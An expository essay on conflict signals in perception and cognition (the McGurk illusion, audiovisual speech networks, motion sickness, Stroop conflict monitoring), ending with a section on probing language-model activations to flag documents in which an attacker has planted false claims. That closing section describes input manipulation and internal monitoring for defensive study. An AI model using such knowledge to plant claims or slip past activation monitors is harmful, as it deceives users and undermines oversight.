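
| Voice and lips | People's answers | Causal inference model | Forced fusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" with "ga" lips | 57% "ba", 40% "da" | 51% "ba", 49% "da" | over 99% "da" |
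| "ga" with "ba" lips | 96% "ga", 2% "da" | 97% "ga" | over 99% "da" |

Across the six mismatched combinations, the causal inference model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95, compared with 0.21 for forced fusion. Magnotti and Beauchamp set the noise levels and the map by hand instead of fitting them to the answers, so the good match is not simply due to more adjustable parameters.

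### Massaro's objections

Massaro (2017), in *The McGurk Effect*, compares the illusion to Piltdown Man, a fossil hoax that misled scientists for about four decades while they neglected other evidence. Massaro argues that a handful of syllable pairs cannot distinguish between theories. Of the nine combinations in Magnotti and Beauchamp's test, three have matching sound and lips, and almost everyone gets those right. Massaro also argues that nobody measured how likely listeners thought a single talker was, so the model involves as much assumption as prediction.

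This second criticism is only partly fair. The model calculates the probability of one talker from the map and the noise, rather than setting it separately for each pair. But the map is an assumption, and the experiment did not test the probability directly because participants reported only syllables. Most participants in the 1976 study heard the reverse pairing as "bagba" or "gaba", but Magnotti and Beauchamp's participants could not choose either answer. Some of the 96% who chose "ga" may therefore have heard both consonants.

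Massaro's alternative, the fuzzy logical model of perception, has no step that estimates the number of talkers. Each cue gives every syllable a degree of support, and the model multiplies the two. If *a*_k is the sound's support for syllable *k* and *v*_k is the lips' support, the probability of reporting that syllable is

*P*(*k*) = *a*_k*v*_k / Σ_j *a*_j*v*_j

where the sum covers all the possible syllables. Suppose that the sound supports "ba", "da" and "ga" at 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and the lips support them at 0.02, 0.48 and 0.50. The products are 0.012, 0.182 and 0.010, which add up to 0.204, so the probability of "da" is 0.182 / 0.204, or 0.89. "Da" wins even though neither cue favours it, because it is the only syllable that both cues find plausible.

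Suppose instead that a person really says "da", with support of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15 from the sound and 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 from the lips. The products add up to 0.48, and the probability of "da" is 0.88. This is almost the same probability as before, even though the cues now agree. The total was lower when they conflicted, at 0.204, but dividing by the total removes that difference from the answer.

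Massaro tested this model on 82 people, varying both the sound and the lip movements in five steps between two syllables. It fairly consistently described their answers better than a model in which people use only one sense at a time, and the participants did not split into people who combine the senses and people who don't. The all-or-none pattern that Basu Mallick and colleagues found is still compatible with gradual differences between people. A small difference in how two listeners weigh the cues could push one just over the boundary to "da" on almost every trial and leave the other just short of it.

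### Whether listeners can still find the conflict

Although early sensory areas keep the separate signals after a merger, people may not be able to use them. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, tested this by asking people to pick the odd one out using any difference they could find. Suppose two cues both indicate a slant of 30 degrees for one surface, but indicate 28 and 32 degrees for another. If the cues have equal weight, the average is 30 degrees for both surfaces, so a person can tell them apart only by using the separate cues.

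People lost information about the individual cues when they combined two visual cues, binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' images) and texture, but not when they combined vision with touch. This difference makes sense, because two visual cues at the same point almost always come from the same surface, while a hand may be touching something other than what the eyes are looking at. The visual loss applied to differences close to the limit of what people can distinguish, so it does not mean that people would miss a large conflict.

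Speech combines sight and hearing, so Hillis and colleagues' results suggest that listeners might keep the separate cues. But speech differs from judging a shape because the listener has to sort the result into a syllable. McGurk's closed-eyes test doesn't show whether a listener can still access both cues, because closing the eyes removes the visual one.

Listeners can know about a mismatch and still hear the fused syllable. MacDonald notes that people kept experiencing the illusion after someone pointed it out. Magnotti and Beauchamp describe an experiment that paired a man's voice with a woman's face, or the reverse. Participants noticed the mismatch, but the illusion was just as strong. The model provides one explanation. If the probability of one talker is 0.4, the best judgement is that there are two, but the fused position still has a weight of 0.4, which may be enough to change the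 syllable.

The conflict might still slightly lower people's confidence in what they heard. Kimmet, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Metacognition and Causal Inference in Audiovisual Speech*, asked people to name the syllable in each clip and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. One experiment compared clips that produced the same answer, such as a real "da" and a "ba" voice paired with "ka" lips that people also heard as "da". Average confidence was 91.8 when the voice and lips matched and 82.9 when they conflicted. The evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.03), and the difference wasn't reliable for any of the four syllables alone.

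Another experiment compared fused clips with mismatched clips that people rarely fuse, again in cases where people reported the same syllable for both. Confidence was 87.6 for the fused clips and 88.6 for the others, not a reliable difference. So people's confidence could not be used to tell whether they had merged the conflicting cues or kept them apart. The drop from 91.8 to 82.9 may not be a sign of conflict either, since a fused "da" could just be a less clear example of "da". Background noise in a recording might lower confidence in the same way.

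Brain recordings provide better evidence that a mismatch registers. *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect* (Grasse and Tata, 2024) describes a 2015 EEG study by Roa Romero, Senkowski and Keil. Mismatched syllables produced a smaller early response than matching ones, followed by an early and then a late reduction in beta waves, a faster rhythm than alpha. Roa Romero and colleagues interpreted the early beta reduction as detection of the mismatch and the late one as merging of the syllables into a coherent percept. The recordings show that the brain responds differently to the two kinds of clip, but the difference could also reflect the extra effort of identifying an unclear syllable.

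### Speech-recognition networks also fuse

AV-HuBERT is a neural network that transcribes speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. Separate parts of the network extract features from the sound and the video, and transformer layers then combine them. Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, gave it 25 clips of a "ba" voice with "ga" lips and 25 in which both were "ba". The network output "da" for 17 of the mismatched clips (68%) and "ba" for the other eight. It output "ba" for 24 of the 25 matching clips, so it does not generally tend to output "da".

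Portillo López also showed one mismatched clip to each of 44 people. Twenty-one heard "da" (47.7%), 14 heard "ba" (31.8%), six heard "ga" and three heard "pa". The network's rate for "ba" was almost identical, at 32%.

The network was also confident. On the mismatched clips, it gave "da" an average probability of 82%, about as high as its confidence in "ba" on the matching clips. These probabilities come from a function called softmax, which turns the network's raw score *z*_y for each possible output into

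*P*(*y*) = e^(*z*_y) / Σ_i e^(*z*_i)

As in Massaro's formula, each output's probability is its share of a total. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they show only how the outputs compare with each other. None of the outputs means "the lips and the voice disagree". When a fused output has a high probability, someone who saw only the transcript and that probability would have no reason to suspect that the clip was dubbed.

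The comparison with people is much less certain. With so few clips and people, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in fusion rates runs from about 3 percentage points lower in the network to 44 points higher, so the network may not fuse more often than people. The close match in "ba" answers is also weak evidence, because the true rates could differ by more than 20 points in either direction. Language also complicates the comparison, because the speakers and human participants were Spanish, while AV-HuBERT learned from English talks.

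Portillo López attributes the variety in people's answers to random noise in their perception, which the network lacks. But each person saw only one clip, so the experiment can't distinguish noise within a person from stable differences between people. Basu Mallick and colleagues found that most of their students gave nearly the same answer every time they saw a given clip, which favours stable differences.

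A larger comparison shows that networks and people can produce similar percentages while behaving differently. In *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 100 variants of AV-HuBERT by adding small random changes to its early transformer layers, and compared them with 100 people on clips from eight talkers. The networks gave an answer other than "ba" 59% of the time, and people 56%.

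| First sound reported | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anything other than "b" | 59% | 56% |
| A fused sound, such as "d" or "th" | 21% | 41% |
| No consonant, such as "ah" | 30% | 3% |
| "g" | 0.3% | 6% |

The networks fused the syllables half as often as people did, and dropped the consonant correspondingly more often. They also dropped it 58% of the time when shown the "ga" lips without sound, so many of their answers to the mismatched clips may have followed the lips instead of combining both cues. On the reverse pairing, the networks answered "g" 91% of the time, close to the 96% for people, so they do not fuse every mismatch.

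Portillo López found a fusion rate more than three times as high as Ma and colleagues did for the same network architecture. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because Portillo López tracked only the probabilities of "ba", "ga" and "da", while Ma and colleagues classified whatever the network transcribed, including "ah". People also report more fusion when they have only three options. The two studies also used different clips, and the choice of clip alone can change people's fusion rates by a factor of three or more.

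### Training on noisy speech

Grasse and Tata investigated why networks fuse mismatched sounds and lip movements. They used real words, such as the sound of "mail" with lips saying "deal", which can combine into "nail". They tested AV-HuBERT, the older Deep AVSR and a small network of their own, comparing versions of each trained on clean speech with versions trained on speech mixed with noise.

Grasse and Tata compared the network's embedding of each mismatched clip (the list of numbers that represents it) with its embeddings of matching clips, instead of asking for a transcript. If the nearest examples were clips of "nail", they counted the result as fusion. They didn't train a classifier for this step because it might have learned to fuse the cues itself.

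Every network gave more fused answers and more answers that followed the lips after training on noisy speech. This makes sense because a network trained on clear speech can mostly ignore the lips. In their own network, Grasse and Tata varied the loudness of background voices during training. Fusion increased until the noise was moderately louder than the speech. But when the noise was at least ten times as powerful as the speech, fusion disappeared and the network always followed the sound. Grasse and Tata could not explain this. The network still identified at least 95% of clips whose sound and lips matched, so its overall accuracy did not reveal the change.

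All the networks produced fused words less often than the 14 people who took the same test. But the human rate is hard to interpret, because people chose the supposedly fused word 74% of the time even when the screen was blank. Many of them may have misheard the recorded word, in which case the lips had little effect on their answers.

Deep AVSR and Grasse and Tata's network were never trained on mismatched speech, so their training did not reward detecting it. By contrast, the artificial network that developed "opposite" units for detecting motion conflicts was trained on situations with one cause and with two. AV-HuBERT falls in between. Its training hides parts of the lip video by replacing them with lip movements from other clips, and Grasse and Tata point out that this forces the network to identify mismatches. It may therefore compute a conflict signal and still output "da" with high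 confidence.

### What the activations might still contain

None of these studies tested whether such a signal exists. Grasse and Tata examined the networks' embeddings, but measured only which word each embedding was nearest to. The embedding of a fused clip can be nearest to "nail" and still differ in a consistent way from that of a genuine "nail", and a probe might detect that difference. Ma and colleagues leave the network's internal structure to future work. Grasse and Tata suggest checking whether networks detect the mismatch early and merge the cues later, as Roa Romero and colleagues proposed for the brain.

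A probe trained to separate genuine "da" clips from fused ones could succeed just by recognising "ga" lips. A better test would combine "ba" and "ga" sounds and lip movements in all four ways, and train the probe to separate the two matching pairs from the two mismatched ones. Each sound and each lip movement then appears equally often in both groups. A linear probe that only added a score for the sound to a score for the lips would fail, because the scores of the two matching pairs would add up to the same total as those of the two mismatched pairs. To succeed, it would need activations that represent how the sound and lips relate. Researchers would also have to dub the matching clips with a second recording of the same syllable, so that the probe could not rely on traces of editing.

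Running this test at every layer could separate two explanations for a confident "da". If a probe detected the conflict in the early layers but not in the later ones, the network would have represented the conflict and then lost that information. If probes could not detect the conflict at any layer, even when they could decode the sound and the lip movements separately, the network probably never represented it.

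## How the brain uses conflict as a warning: motion sickness and the Stroop task

People who experience the McGurk illusion usually hear a clear syllable and feel nothing unusual, but other conflicts between cues can have an obvious effect on the body. When people read in a moving car, their eyes see a page that stays still relative to them, while their inner ear senses the car's turns and stops. Many feel sick, and researchers have long debated whether that sickness is a warning.

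Stronger motion does not always cause more sickness. Golding (2006) notes in *Motion sickness susceptibility* that horse riding can bruise people without making them nauseous, while a slow swell that repeats every five seconds is close to the most nauseating motion possible. Someone at the front of a wide-screen cinema can feel sick while sitting still, because their eyes register motion and their inner ear does not.

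### Comparing sensation with expectation

James Reason, who developed the sensory conflict theory of motion sickness with J. J. Brand in the 1970s, concluded that the important conflict is between what the senses register now and what past experience has led the brain to expect. In the simplest version of the theory, people become sick when their senses disagree with each other. Reason saw that this version does not explain why people who stay in a sickening environment eventually recover, even though their senses still disagree just as much (Oman, 1982, *A Heuristic Mathematical Model for the Dynamics of Sensory Conflict*).

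Sailors who return to land provide further support. Golding writes that the ground can seem to tilt under them, and a few become motion sick until they readjust, usually within hours. Their eyes and inner ears agree again, but the pattern of signals differs from the one they got used to at sea.

Oman turned Reason's idea into equations from control engineering. In the model, the brain keeps a running estimate *x̂* of the body's position and motion, and uses it to calculate the sensory signals it should be receiving, *â*. The conflict is the difference between the actual signals *a* and the expected ones:

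*c* = *a* − *â*

Each of these is a list of numbers, with entries for the eyes, the inner ear and the other senses. The conflict then corrects the estimate, which changes at the rate

*Ax̂* + *Bm* + *Kc*

The first term predicts how the body would move without any muscle commands. The second adds the expected effect of the commands *m*, and the third moves the estimate towards the sensory evidence. *K* gives noisier senses less weight, much as the brain weights cues by their reliability when it combines them.

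Suppose a person on a ship turns their head at 20 degrees per second. The brain issued the command, so it expects the inner ear to register 20. If the ship's motion adds 8, the inner ear registers 28, and the conflict is the difference, 8. On land, the same head turn would cause no conflict.

In this model, conflict is usually useful because it reveals an unexpected push and helps the person stay upright. Discomfort depends on conflict averaged over time, which would explain why a brief stumble doesn't cause nausea but hours on a rough sea can. Lackner (2014), in *Motion sickness*, estimates that sensitivity to motion and speed of adaptation each vary about tenfold between people, and that the rate at which symptoms fade varies a hundredfold. Multiplying these gives a 10,000-fold range in susceptibility.

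### Evidence that expectation matters

Drivers almost never get carsick, while their passengers often do. The theory explains this, since drivers know which way the car is about to turn. But drivers also control the car, and control might protect them in some other way. Lackner's group separated anticipation from control by seating pairs of people side by side on a rotating device. One person turned a handle that controlled the motion. The other rested a hand on a linked handle, which moved slightly before the device did. Both were equally susceptible to sickness, so anticipating the motion, rather than controlling it, seems to protect drivers.

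A predictable sound can also reduce motion sickness, at least in mice. In *The Neural Mechanism of Motion Sickness Alleviation by Anticipatory Sound*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) rotated mice for 40 seconds at five times the force of gravity, once a day for ten days. Some mice heard three seconds of noise just before the rotation started and just before it stopped, while others heard the noise at random times during the rotation. From the sixth day, the mice with the predictable sound circled less afterwards than mice that heard no cue, and on the tenth day they ate more. The randomly timed sound did not help. When the researchers removed the predictable sound on day 11, its benefit disappeared.

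The mice's circling after a violent rotation is only a rough substitute for human nausea, and the sound did not prevent their body temperature from dropping. Wan and colleagues traced the benefit to a pathway from the central amygdala that inhibits balance neurons in the brainstem. This pathway could weaken the response to any expected rotation without calculating the exact difference between expected and actual motion.

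Neurons that could carry Oman's conflict signal exist, although nobody had recorded them when the model appeared in 1982. *Rapid adaptation of multisensory integration in vestibular pathways* describes cells in the brainstem's vestibular nuclei that respond mainly when something other than the animal moves its head. When the animal moves its own head, the inner ear still sends a strong signal, but these cells barely respond, apparently because the brain subtracts a prediction from the cerebellum. The cells probably help animals keep their balance, but this doesn't establish whether their activity also causes motion sickness.

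### Conflicts that cause no sickness

Lackner describes a conflict that ought to make people very sick, but nobody feels sick. A person walks forwards on a circular treadmill inside a large striped drum, which turns in the direction that normally accompanies walking backwards. The person soon feels they are moving backwards. Some people also feel their legs stepping backwards, while others feel, paradoxically, that their forward steps are pushing them back. The brain seems to resolve the conflict by reinterpreting the steps, and Lackner considers it an open question why the brain does this for some conflicts but not others.

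Weightlessness can also remove the effect of a conflict. Tilting the head while spinning stimulates the inner ear in a very unusual way, and on the ground most people can do it only a few times before they become severely sick. Nine Skylab astronauts were highly susceptible before launch, but none felt sick when they repeated the test in orbit from the sixth day onwards. Later tests on aircraft that produce brief weightlessness found the same protection as soon as weightlessness began, so the astronauts had not simply adapted. Lackner's explanation is that, without gravity, the brain stops converting signals from the inner ear's rotation sensors into a sense of having turned. The unusual signals still arrive, but they no longer conflict with anything. In the terms used for AI models, the conflict is objective but not effective.

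Motion sickness can also occur without an obvious conflict. Slow vertical motion in the dark is very nauseating, although the eyes provide no evidence that could contradict the inner ear. One possible explanation, which Golding discusses, is that the motion is ambiguous. The brain usually interprets fast changes in force as the body moving through space and slow ones as the body tilting, but at about one cycle every five seconds, both interpretations are plausible. If this explanation is right, the brain's response to motion doesn't cleanly separate conflict from ordinary uncertainty.

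### Why conflict might make people vomit

Treisman proposed in 1977 that motion sickness involves the stomach because it is a defence against poison, triggered by mistake. Many poisons disturb the nervous system, including the senses and the control of the eyes and head. Before there were vehicles, a persistent mismatch between the eyes, the inner ear and the body's movements could therefore have been a sign that an animal had eaten something toxic, and vomiting would have removed what remained.

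An alarm like this could be worth having even if it were usually wrong. Suppose that keeping a poison down harms an animal 100 times as much as losing a good meal. If the probability of poisoning is *p*, vomiting is worthwhile when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1%.

The most direct evidence comes from Money and Cheung's *Another function of the inner ear* (1983). They surgically removed the balance organs of seven dogs, which then vomited less readily in response to certain poisons. Lackner adds that people without working inner ears are virtually immune to both motion sickness and drugs that induce vomiting. According to Golding, people who get motion sick easily are also more prone to nausea from toxins, chemotherapy and surgery.

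These findings show that the balance system is involved in vomiting, but not that the brain interprets conflict as poisoning. People could differ in how easily anything makes them vomit, which would explain why those prone to one kind of nausea tend to be prone to others. The dog experiment is harder to dismiss, but removing the inner ear takes away all of its input to the brainstem, not just its contribution to conflict. The stomach also affects the balance system, since an irritant in the stomach changes the activity of neurons in the vestibular nuclei.

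Lackner objects that early humans were prey for large cats, and that an animal that is vomiting and unable to move is easy to catch. This makes a false alarm more harmful. If a missed poisoning were only five times as harmful as needless vomiting, vomiting would be worthwhile only when the probability of poisoning was above one in six.

A rival theory attributes motion sickness to reflexes that adjust blood pressure when the body changes position. Golding doubts that these reflexes are important enough, because people without working inner ears correct their blood pressure less than half a second late after a sudden tilt and don't seem to faint often. In 2006, Golding thought the evidence favoured the poison theory. Oman reviewed the evidence in 2012, found it equivocal, and preferred a simpler explanation, in which the brainstem systems that detect unexpected movements and expel poisons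 share some wiring. Brief disturbances in the first system don't spread to the second. Disturbances during long boat journeys can, but people have made such journeys for only 150 to 200 generations. Motion sickness would then be an accident of anatomy with no warning function.

### Conflict between responses

The response conflict in the Stroop task is a clearer case of conflict as a useful signal. When people see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the ink color, they also read the word automatically. Reading it activates the response "red", and they answer more slowly than when the word and ink match.

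People get better at the Stroop task when conflicts are common, which raises the question of how the brain knows when to concentrate. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) objected that most theories didn't explain this and in effect relied on a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that the brain measures conflict between responses and increases control when the conflict is high.

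They illustrated this with an existing neural network model of the Stroop task. One group of units represents the ink colour, another the word, and a third the possible responses. Units for the task, "name the colour" or "read the word", strengthen one of the two pathways. The response units inhibit each other, because a person can say only one word at a time. Conflict is

*E* = −Σ *w*_ij *a*_i *a*_j

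where *a*_i and *a*_j are the activations of two responses, *w*_ij is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum counts each pair once. The weights are negative because the connections are inhibitory, so the minus sign makes the conflict positive.

With a weight of −1, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a conflict of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Activations of 0.6 and 0.5 produce 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, more than three times as much, because neither response is clearly stronger. If only one response is active, the conflict is zero.

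Botvinick and colleagues' measure, which physicists and network researchers call Hopfield energy, also depends on how active the responses are overall, so it distinguishes two strong competing responses from two weak ones. Activations of 0.06 and 0.05 have the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.5, but their conflict is only 0.003. A formula that converts activations into shares of a total, such as Massaro's model of the McGurk illusion, would give the same result for both pairs.

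The conflict measure can't distinguish a contradiction from a free choice. Botvinick and colleagues applied it to a model that completes words. The letters "FI" activate "fish", "find", "fine" and "fire" at once, so conflict is much higher than when the model is given a whole word. Yet no cue is wrong, because every completion is acceptable.

### From conflict to control

In the second part of the theory, the conflict on one trial sets the level of control on the next. If *C* is the strength of control and *t* is the trial number,

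*C*(*t* + 1) = λ*C*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(α*E*(*t*) + β)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old level carries over. The constants α and β convert conflict into control.

Botvinick and colleagues tested this loop with the flanker task, in which people identify the middle letter of a row. In a compatible row, such as SSSSS, all the letters indicate the same response. In an incompatible row, such as SSHSS, the outer letters (the flankers) indicate the wrong one. Control in this task means paying more attention to the middle letter. The model gives the middle position an input of *C* and each side (3 − *C*)/2, so the total stays at 3 as attention shifts.

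The researchers used λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. The table shows the effect of these values if control starts at 1.50 and the trials have the two conflict levels calculated above. (The actual simulation added up conflict over the whole of each trial.)

| Trial | Conflict | Attention to the middle afterwards | Attention to each side afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible | 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.52 |
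| Compatible | 0.09 | 1.71 | 0.64 |
| Compatible | 0.09 | 1.60 | 0.70 |

Attention narrows after the conflict and then gradually relaxes. The loop doesn't need information about whether a trial was incompatible or whether the answer was right.

Gratton, Coles and Donchin had already found this pattern in people in 1992. Compatible and incompatible rows were equally common and came in random order. After an incompatible row, people were faster and more accurate on another incompatible row, but slower on a compatible one. Greater alertness alone would have made them faster on both, whereas narrowing their attention to the middle letter would have reduced the help they got from matching flankers. The simulated loop reproduced both the improvement and the slowing.

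### The anterior cingulate cortex

Botvinick and colleagues located the conflict detector in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of each frontal lobe. Brain scans had shown that the ACC was more active in the Stroop task when the word named a different colour from its ink. It was also more active when people had to think of a verb to go with a noun, but this increase disappeared once practice with the same nouns had made their answers automatic.

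The ACC might have been exerting control rather than detecting conflict. To find out which, Botvinick and colleagues used the fact that people are more focused when conflicts are frequent. If the ACC exerted control, it should respond most strongly to conflicts in blocks of trials where they were frequent. In a scanning study of the Stroop task, it responded more strongly to conflicts in blocks where they were rare. Control was weak in those blocks and the word interfered more, so the stronger response is expected of a region that detects conflict.

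Errors also activate the region. About 100 to 150 milliseconds after a person's muscles begin to make a wrong response, electrodes on the scalp record a peak called the error-related negativity. The brain might detect the error by comparing the response with the correct answer, but that leaves unclear why the person didn't give the correct answer if it was available.

Conflict monitoring offers a solution. Fast errors often happen because people respond before they have finished processing the stimulus. Processing then continues, and the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still under way. Recordings from the muscles of both hands showed that the two responses overlap and that the negativity coincides with the overlap. When people had to wait two seconds before responding, which gave the competition time to settle, their errors produced no negativity. Larger negativities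 also preceded slower responses on the next trial, as expected if conflict makes people more cautious.

If errors and conflict produce the same signal, both should activate the same part of the ACC. *Anterior Cingulate Cortex, Error Detection, and the Online Monitoring of Performance* (Carter, Braver and colleagues, 1998) tested this with sequences of letters. People pressed one key if an X followed an A and another key for every other pair. Since 70% of the pairs were A then X, people came to expect an X after every A and were ready to press the first key whenever they saw an X. An A followed by another letter, or an X that followed a letter other than A, therefore caused conflict. The ACC was more active on these trials even when people answered correctly, and errors activated the same area.

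The theory also requires the conflict signal to have an effect. Kerns, Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2004 by scanning people during the Stroop task. Stronger conflict-related activity in the ACC on one trial predicted a larger adjustment in behaviour on the next, along with more activity in the prefrontal cortex, where the theory locates control. This links the conflict signal to control, although a correlation between successive trials does not prove that activity in one region causes the change in the other.

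### Repetition of letters and colours

The sequence effect could arise without control, because consecutive trials often share features. The two-letter flanker task has only four rows: SSSSS, HHHHH, SSHSS and HHSHH. The table shows what can repeat when the second row is incompatible.

| First row | Second row | What repeats |
|---|---|---|
| SSHSS (incompatible) | SSHSS or HHSHH | Everything or nothing |
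| SSSSS (compatible) | SSHSS or HHSHH | Only the flankers or only the middle letter |

People respond quickly when a row of letters repeats exactly. They can be slow when only part of the row repeats, because the repeated letter brings back a memory of the previous row, which no longer fits. This would make people respond faster to incompatible rows that follow incompatible rows, as Gratton and colleagues found. In 2003, Mayr, Awh and Laurey reported that the effect in their flanker experiment came entirely from exact repetitions.

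Kerns and colleagues controlled for repetitions and still found an adjustment. In 2014, Schmidt and Weissman alternated between a left-right task and an up-down task, so that neither the stimuli nor the responses could repeat from one trial to the next. The sequence effect remained. The review *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects* lists replications in many other tasks, including some with numbers, faces and emotional words. Repetition probably exaggerates the effect in some experiments, but it can't fully explain it.

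### Other explanations of the signal

Even if people adjust after conflict, the ACC might be responding to something other than conflict. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* notes that researchers still disagree about whether it detects conflict, the likelihood of an error, or the time a person spends on a task. These are hard to separate because difficult trials usually involve all three.

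Brown and Braver proposed in 2005 that the ACC learns which situations tend to lead to errors. In their experiment, the ACC became more active after cues that people had learned to associate with frequent errors, even when the trial involved no conflict and they responded correctly. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues failed to find this effect in several later experiments, which weakens the case for error likelihood as a general explanation of ACC activity.

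In 2011, Alexander and Brown proposed a model in which the region predicts the outcomes of actions and responds when an expected outcome doesn't occur. As in Oman's account of motion sickness, the signal is a difference between expectation and reality. The model can reproduce the usual results from conflict tasks without measuring conflict. It also explains why unexpected successes can activate the region, which is hard to explain with a theory based only on competing responses.

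The simplest alternative explanation is that the signal reflects how long people take to respond. People take longer on conflict trials, and a region that is active for longer produces a larger signal in a brain scan. Grinband and colleagues found in 2011 that activity in the area followed response time, and that slow trials without conflict produced more activity than fast trials with conflict. Defenders of the conflict theory replied that slow trials are often slow because several responses are competing, even when the word and ink match. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can no longer tell from the stimulus how much conflict a trial contains.

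Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen broadened the theory in 2013. They proposed that the ACC estimates whether additional control is worth the effort, a quantity they called the expected value of control:

expected value = Σ (probability of each outcome × its value) − cost of control

Suppose that concentrating raises a person's chance of a correct answer from 80% to 95%, but takes effort equivalent to losing one point. If a correct answer earns ten points, concentrating is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 points, compared with 8 for not concentrating. If it earns only four points, concentrating is worth 2.8 and not concentrating 3.2. The same conflict should therefore increase control in the first case but not in the second. Conflict is still evidence that control would help, but it is only one input to the decision. This theory can accommodate most of the findings, partly because it can fit many different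 results if the values of reward and effort are chosen to suit them.

Researchers also disagree about whether people have to notice the conflict. *Experience a conflict—either consciously or not* (Abrahamse and Braem, 2015) discusses an argument by Desender and colleagues that people adjust only after conflicts they consciously experience. The loop in Botvinick and colleagues' model does not require conscious experience. Experiencing conflict may also be slightly unpleasant, and *When conflict influences liking* suggests that this unpleasantness could help trigger control. If so, the Stroop task and motion sickness would both involve an unpleasant reaction to conflict, though the reaction is far milder in the Stroop task.

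### Brain damage and single neurons

Scans show that the ACC is active during conflict, but only studies of people with damage to it can show whether people need it to handle conflict. In 2005, Fellows and Farah tested four people with damage to its upper part. Their Stroop interference was normal, and they adjusted normally when the task called for more control. In 2007, di Pellegrino and colleagues tested people with damage further forward. These people also showed normal interference, but conflict on one trial did not reduce their interference on the next.

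In 2012, Sheth and colleagues reported on patients tested before and after surgeons destroyed a small part of their ACC to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Neurons in the area fired more when the task involved more conflict. Before the operation, the patients' responses depended on how much conflict the previous trial had contained, but afterwards they no longer did.

The last two studies fit the theory well, since people without a conflict detector should still experience interference but fail to learn from it. Fellows and Farah's results do not fit, unless their patients had recovered by using other brain regions. All three groups were small and the damage was in different places, so the evidence supports a role for the ACC but does not show that it is necessary.

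Recordings from single neurons also show that the brain signals both conflict in general and the particular kind of conflict. Fu and colleagues (2022) recorded from the medial frontal cortex, which includes the ACC, while patients with electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy did the Stroop task and a second task with two other kinds of conflict. Some neurons responded to conflict in only one task and others in both, and they were mixed with neurons that responded to errors or to how likely conflict was. A decoder trained to detect conflict from the activity in one task could also detect it in the other.

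Some neurons also signalled conflict after the patient had responded. Fu and colleagues found that this late signal updated the estimate of how likely conflict was on future trials. Time on task alone can't easily explain these results, because a region that only tracked time would not be expected to distinguish kinds of conflict or keep a running estimate of how common they are.

### What the signal leaves out

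In Botvinick and colleagues' formula, activations of 0.6 for "red" and 0.5 for "green" produce the same conflict as 0.5 for "red" and 0.6 for "green", so the amount of conflict doesn't indicate which response is correct. In the Stroop task, that depends on the instructions. Someone naming the ink colour responds to conflict by strengthening the colour pathway, while someone reading the word would need to strengthen the word pathway. If the instructions were wrong, more control would make the person follow them more closely and give the wrong answer more reliably.

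Oman's conflict signal is more informative because it has a separate entry for each sense and shows the direction of each mismatch. But when a sense and an expectation disagree, either could be wrong. On a ship, the inner ear is accurate and the expectation is out of date. After a poisoning, the expectation may be accurate and the senses distorted. When someone reads in a turning car, the eyes and inner ear can both be accurate, since the page is still relative to the reader while the car turns.

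Neither formula includes the cause of a conflict. When the word "red" appears in green ink, the two responses compete in the same way whether someone chose the ink to trip up the reader or the printer had the wrong cartridge.

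## Finding manipulated inputs through conflict inside a model

An attacker who plants a false claim in a document may contradict something that a language model learned in training. In laboratory tests, probes can detect such conflicts in a model's activations fairly well, so a probe could flag one before the model answers. However, documents also contradict models for harmless reasons, such as being newer than the training text, so a developer who wants to catch attackers needs to know how often a conflict comes from manipulation.

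### Creating conflicts on purpose

To train a conflict probe, researchers need examples known to contain a conflict, so they first record the model's answer to each question alone. *ReCon* (2026), a method for training models on conflicting documents, repeats this step for each model because a passage that contradicts one model's memory can agree with another's.

The next step is to edit a passage, and *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) introduced a largely automatic way to do this. A program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces that answer wherever it occurs in the passage. For example, a passage that credits Michael Curtiz with directing *Casablanca* might credit Billy Wilder instead. If the model has learned the right answer, the original passage supports its memory and the edited one contradicts it, and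 the two passages differ only in that answer.

Zhao and colleagues used a dataset of such pairs, NQSwap, in the 2024 experiment that later conflict probes build on. They read Llama3-8B's activations at the last token before the reply, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position. Their probe turns its score *s* into a probability:

*P*(conflict) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

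A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88.

### Where the signal appears

Zhao and colleagues' probes did no better than guessing in the early layers and reached about 90% accuracy at layer 14 of 32. This makes sense because the residual stream can't represent the contradiction until it contains both the passage's claim and the remembered answer. The researchers also trained probes on what each attention and feed-forward block adds to the stream. After layer 14, these probes did much worse than probes on the stream itself, which suggests the later layers carry the conflict signal forward without adding to it.

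Zhao and colleagues then trained a second set of probes, using only the conflicting passages, to predict whether the model would give the passage's answer or its own. These probes improved until layer 16. Between layers 20 and 30, the activations were more uneven when the model was about to follow the passage, with a few large numbers and many small ones. The researchers conclude that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. The two-layer gap between the sets of probes is weak evidence for that order, since they learned from different examples. But the result is useful for defence whichever order is correct, because a monitor could predict that the model will follow a conflicting document before it writes anything.

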